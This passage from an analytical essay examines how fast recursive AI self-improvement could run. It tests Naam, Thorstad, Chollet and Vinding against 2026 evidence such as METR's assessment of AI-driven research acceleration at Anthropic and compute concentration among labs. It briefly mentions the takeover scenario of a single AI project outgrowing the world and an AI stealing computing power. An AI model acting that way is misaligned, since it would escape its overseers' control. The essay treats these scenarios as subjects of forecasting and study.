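### An illustration of returns

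None of these arguments settles how fast a feedback loop would run. That depends on whether the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them.

Suppose an AI has capability I and supplies research effort equal to I. If the next unit of capability requires effort proportional to Iᵖ, capability grows at a rate proportional to I divided by Iᵖ, or I¹⁻ᵖ. Each doubling then takes 2ᵖ times as long as the one before, so the time later doublings take depends heavily on p.

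| p | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time to reach 16 times the starting capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four times as much | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 years |
| 0 | Twice as much | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 years |
| −1 | The same | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 22.5 months |

With p = −1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into two years. No real system could do this, so the formula must fail at some point, but it could fail after growth has already been explosive. The dispute over speed therefore depends on whether p is positive, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, or negative, so that each takes less time. The system improves itself in every row of the table, so recursive self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion.

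The formula also has no term for locality. The variable I could be the capability of one AI, one company or all the world's AI research. If everyone shares each improvement immediately, nobody gets ahead, whatever the value of p.

Faster growth does make delays in sharing matter more. Suppose one project stays a month behind another. With p = 0, the leader is always about 6 per cent more capable. With p = −1, it is about 8 per cent more capable after a year and twice as capable after 23 months. Hanson's argument about leaks holds only if information leaks quickly compared with the time capability takes to double.

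### Naam's square law

Ramez Naam thinks building better minds gets harder too quickly for runaway self-improvement. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet many of their calculations remain difficult because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Naam calculated that if designing a mind of intelligence N similarly takes N² units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

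The 70 per cent figure comes from giving the AI less time than its makers had. A team of intelligence 1 has to do four units of work to build an AI of intelligence 2. If that AI has only enough time for two units, it can build a mind of intelligence about 1.4, the square root of 2, which is 70 per cent of its own. In the time its makers had, it could do eight units and build a mind of intelligence 2.8, an improvement of about 40 per cent.

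Naam's follow-up, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, avoids this problem by starting with a mind of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2. Progress still levels off under almost every rule in which difficulty rises faster than intelligence. Under the square law, if every mind gets the same time, the next few minds reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and none exceeds 4.

That ceiling exists because each mind has to design its successor from scratch. If it could improve the existing design instead, it would need to do only the extra work the better design requires, and the square law would correspond to the p = 1 row of the table. Capability would then rise by the same amount every year without limit, though much too slowly for foom. So if the square law is true, Naam's conclusion about speed still holds.

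The evidence for the law is an analogy with chemistry and other hard computing problems. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that such problems are hardest when the answer must be exact. For example, by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Gwern also points out that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power, while a capable AI could acquire more, and that a small advantage at a task can have large consequences. These objections remove much of the reason for thinking p must be as high as 1, though they don't establish that p is negative. In another reply to Naam, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

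### Thorstad on good ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad has better data. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he asks what growth the hypothesis requires. Even if AI's intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In the notation above, Bostrom's model has a p of about −0.8.

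Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that past acceleration isn't enough. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond when people catch the easy ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chip capacity kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the pace only by using vastly more labour and money.

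The chip figures support Thorstad's argument less than they appear to. Chips doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so an 18-fold rise in the effort needed means that each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the last. In the illustration, doublings speed up unless each needs more than twice as much effort as the last. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the research effort available, each would have taken a little under 0.6 times as long as the one before. That again implies a p of about −0.8, close to the value in Bostrom's model.

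This assumption strongly favours an explosion, because a chip with twice the capacity doesn't do twice the research. But the doublings would have sped up if each had raised the research effort by more than 14 per cent. An explosion is therefore possible even with falling research productivity, and depends largely on how much each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Physical limits could still end the process early. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it has already ended.

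His demand for extraordinary evidence also applies mainly to an extreme version of the hypothesis, in which growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends the claim of a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This much weaker claim needs correspondingly less evidence.

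### Chollet on science

In his 2017 essay, François Chollet shares Vinding's view that most human ability resides in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He adds that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings. He also argues that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but he judges its progress to be roughly linear even though the number of researchers and their spending have grown exponentially.

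One reply is Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that science has given researchers better tools but has not redesigned their brains. Most of the extra effort came from employing more people. The example is still useful evidence about how quickly discoveries get harder.

The strength of that evidence depends on the unit used to measure progress. Moore's law, for example, was exponential when counted in transistors per chip but linear when counted in doublings. Finding p requires measuring how much more research a system can do after each improvement, and counting important discoveries does not measure that.

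## How the arguments have fared against AI progress

Vinding attached dates or probabilities to several of his claims, so they are easier to check than most of the material on his list. His forecasts about AI have mostly failed, while those about the economy have either held up so far or can't be judged yet.

| Claim | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth in the largest training runs seems to have ended in 2018 | 2021 | Wrong |
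| Limits on money, memory and data will probably slow AI within a few years | 2023–24 | Wrong for AI as a whole, partly right for one stage of training |
| A doubling of computing power per dollar every two years would be optimistic | 2023–24 | Too pessimistic so far |
| The chance that US or world GDP more than doubles by 2027 is below 10 per cent | 2023–24 | No doubling, and almost no time left for one |
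| The chance that self-improving AI leads to an economy that doubles in under a year is below 20 per cent | 2022 | Not yet tested |

### The predicted slowdown

In 2021 Vinding argued that computer hardware was improving more slowly. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown exponentially from 2012 to 2018, which was awkward for his argument. He replied that this growth "does not appear to have continued after 2018", and that much of it had been unsustainable anyway, since DeepMind had lost more than $1 billion in three years.

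The growth continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. DeepMind's losses now look small next to OpenAI's expected spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

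In March 2023 Vinding added an appendix to his essay on the two models of growth, and he last revised it in September 2024. In the appendix he made the milder claim that growth in training compute had gradually slowed since about 2018, and he gave three reasons to expect large models' capabilities to improve more slowly.

The first was cost. The researchers Lohn and Musser had calculated that if the largest models kept growing at the average rate since 2012, computing costs would exceed US GDP soon after 2026. The second was memory, because its capacity and speed at most doubled every two years, while the compute that large language models used had been growing about 750-fold. The third was data, because the largest training sets already contained more than a tenth of all high-quality text, and developers would probably use up the rest before 2026.

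Vinding was right that the old growth rates couldn't last. Growth of 750-fold in two years is about 27-fold a year, far more than the fivefold a year that Epoch AI reports. But he was too pessimistic about hardware prices. The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

His main forecast, that the models' abilities would improve more slowly, was wrong on most measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three are weighted towards programming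 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

OpenAI's own records offer some evidence about the limits Vinding described. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models.

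Something therefore held back pretraining at OpenAI for almost three years. Vinding's limits are plausible causes, although the loss figures don't show what the cause was. Those limits didn't hold back AI as a whole, because companies found another way to improve their models. Training on problems with checkable answers also gave the models something to learn from besides human writing. Vinding had mentioned that AI might produce its own training data, but he didn't expect this to keep the trend going.

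Pretraining then recovered. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as support for the claim in his title, which is correct for 2026.

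The factor of seven exaggerates the change somewhat. Most of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the slow rate averages one large drop with a long flat stretch. Part of the acceleration is a recovery from that flat stretch. The test text is also a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

A given loss also does not correspond to any known ability. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would cover that distance in five or six months at the 2026 rate, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

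### How much AI speeds up AI research

A company can also speed up its progress by hiring more people or buying more chips, so faster progress does not necessarily come from AI self-improvement. The best evidence on the cause comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

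The pace of improvement doubled without a matching change in the growth of training compute, though Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubling. This is a problem for Vinding's claim that progress in software largely follows progress in hardware.

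Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own statements point the same way. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress relative to the company's best previous sustained rate. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

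Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace implies a much larger change in researchers' work. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

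Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Tripling output would then take nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and roughly ten times now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold.

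If these numbers are roughly right, they support Vinding's general picture of growth even though his forecast failed. A tenfold gain in research labour only doubled progress, because the other things research needs did not speed up to match. However, the tenfold figure comes from a calculation that assumes such a bottleneck, and its only independent support is the staff's reports. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

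In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), whose model of takeoff speeds came up earlier, now expects AI to take over AI research completely sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating if the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view, which he has heard from economists, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra labour. A shortage could still start to matter a little later, which he always thought more plausible. Some better algorithms may also emerge only when companies train larger models.

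METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the bottleneck argument may soon be tested. If Anthropic's pace doubles again without faster growth in its computing power or staff, bottlenecks are too weak to stop the feedback at this stage. If the pace stays at about twice the old rate while the models become much better researchers, the bottlenecks Vinding describes are limiting progress. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening as long as Anthropic redacts the most important measurements.

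The results so far also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's view. He expected a self-improving system to either get stuck or improve explosively, with only a narrow range of cases in between. Anthropic's models now contribute a great deal to the next generation, and progress has doubled in speed, which is neither getting stuck nor improving explosively. He could reply that this isn't yet self-improvement in his sense. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

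### Do the gains stay with one company?

No AI company has pulled away from the others. Anthropic's models began to improve faster after October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve faster from about February 2026. METR and OpenAI measured different things, but two rivals speeding up within half a year of each other fits an industry in which ideas spread better than it fits a single project with a secret. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google DeepMind was behind both companies in programming by AI agents but still competitive. It also described open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as not too far behind in quality.

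Reasoning models are mixed evidence for Hanson's view that progress consists of many small improvements. One change of approach abruptly raised performance and made later progress two to three times as fast, which is lumpier than his view suggests. But several changes arrived within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and Epoch AI cannot separate their effects. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024 but did not keep the advantage to itself, because its main rivals soon had their own.

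Competitors also trade with one another, as Hanson would expect. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents chips from Google. In Yudkowsky's story the AI rents or steals its computing power, while in practice the leading companies have had to sign contracts worth billions with firms that sell competing models.

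Computing power is still fairly widely spread. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips, weighted by performance, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers or to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media.

The leaders' share is growing, though. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's total kept tripling each year, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Most of the world's AI chips would then be split between two companies rather than held by one, but Hanson's question of how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources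 could outpace everyone else would no longer apply.

Secrecy also makes a local takeoff more likely. Anthropic said it redacted material to avoid accelerating other developers, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture. Both companies use stronger models internally before anyone else can. Comparisons of released models therefore understate the leaders' advantage and miss it in research, where it matters most for self-improvement.

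Faster progress also widens the capability gap between a leader and a rival that is a fixed time behind. The best public models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since reasoning models appeared. At that pace, a rival six months behind trails by 7 points, and it would trail by 14 if everyone progressed twice as fast.

The claim that unites Vinding's list, that no single project will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, has held so far. But no company has yet handed its research over to AI entirely, which would be the hardest test of the claim. The key measure is the delay, in months, between one company's best internal model and an equally capable model at another. Hanson's argument holds if that delay shrinks as research speeds up, but if it stays the same or grows, the leader's advantage in capability will widen.

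### The wider economy

Vinding's forecast that neither US nor world GDP would more than double by 2027 is almost certain to come true. Doubling in the four years from 2023 would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. US GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023. Epoch AI's comparison of AI investment with GDP implies about $33 trillion for 2026, and some of that increase is inflation. To double by the end of 2027, the US economy would have to grow by about two thirds in a single year.

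However, the forecast was safe, and few people on the other side would have bet against it. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, for example, covered the whole century, and Vinding noted in 2021 that even Hanson did not expect a growth explosion within the next couple of decades. The outcome counts against anyone who expected a takeoff by now, but it does little to help decide between Vinding's view and the view that a takeoff will come later.

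Programming is a more informative test, because AI has changed it more than most work. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Suppose that releasing software takes a series of steps and that AI makes only the coding step faster, by a factor of 2.8. A 30 per cent rise in releases would then imply that coding took about 36 per cent of the total time before AI. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would rise to only about 56 per cent above their original level, because the other steps would still take just as long.

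The bottlenecks Vinding describes would produce this pattern. It could change if AI also took over the remaining steps, such as testing and deciding what to build. The study is therefore good evidence about AI as a tool for programmers but weaker evidence about AI as a general substitute for them.

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast from a small base. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached close to $45 billion by May, which is still little more than 0.1 per cent of US GDP. Spending on AI chips and data centres is far larger, at nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of US GDP. But companies are spending this money mostly in the hope of future returns, and it does not yet show that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

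Growth in training compute may soon slow. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, they cannot expand faster than the world produces them. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer stops being worthwhile.

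Vinding made much the same argument about hardware and energy. He expected the limit to matter sooner than it has, but he may still be right that it eventually will. Epoch AI does not predict a sudden halt, since companies could keep improving their chips and algorithms even if their spending stopped growing. METR's findings also concern better algorithms, so AI research could keep accelerating for a while after growth in computing power slows.

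Vinding's remaining forecast is a less than 20 per cent chance that self-improving AI leads to an economy that doubles in under a year. It has no deadline and is still untested. He argued that such an economy would also need an explosion in energy production. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Companies can build many at once, so the delay does not cap growth, but it means orders for power stations, chip factories and construction should surge well before GDP does.
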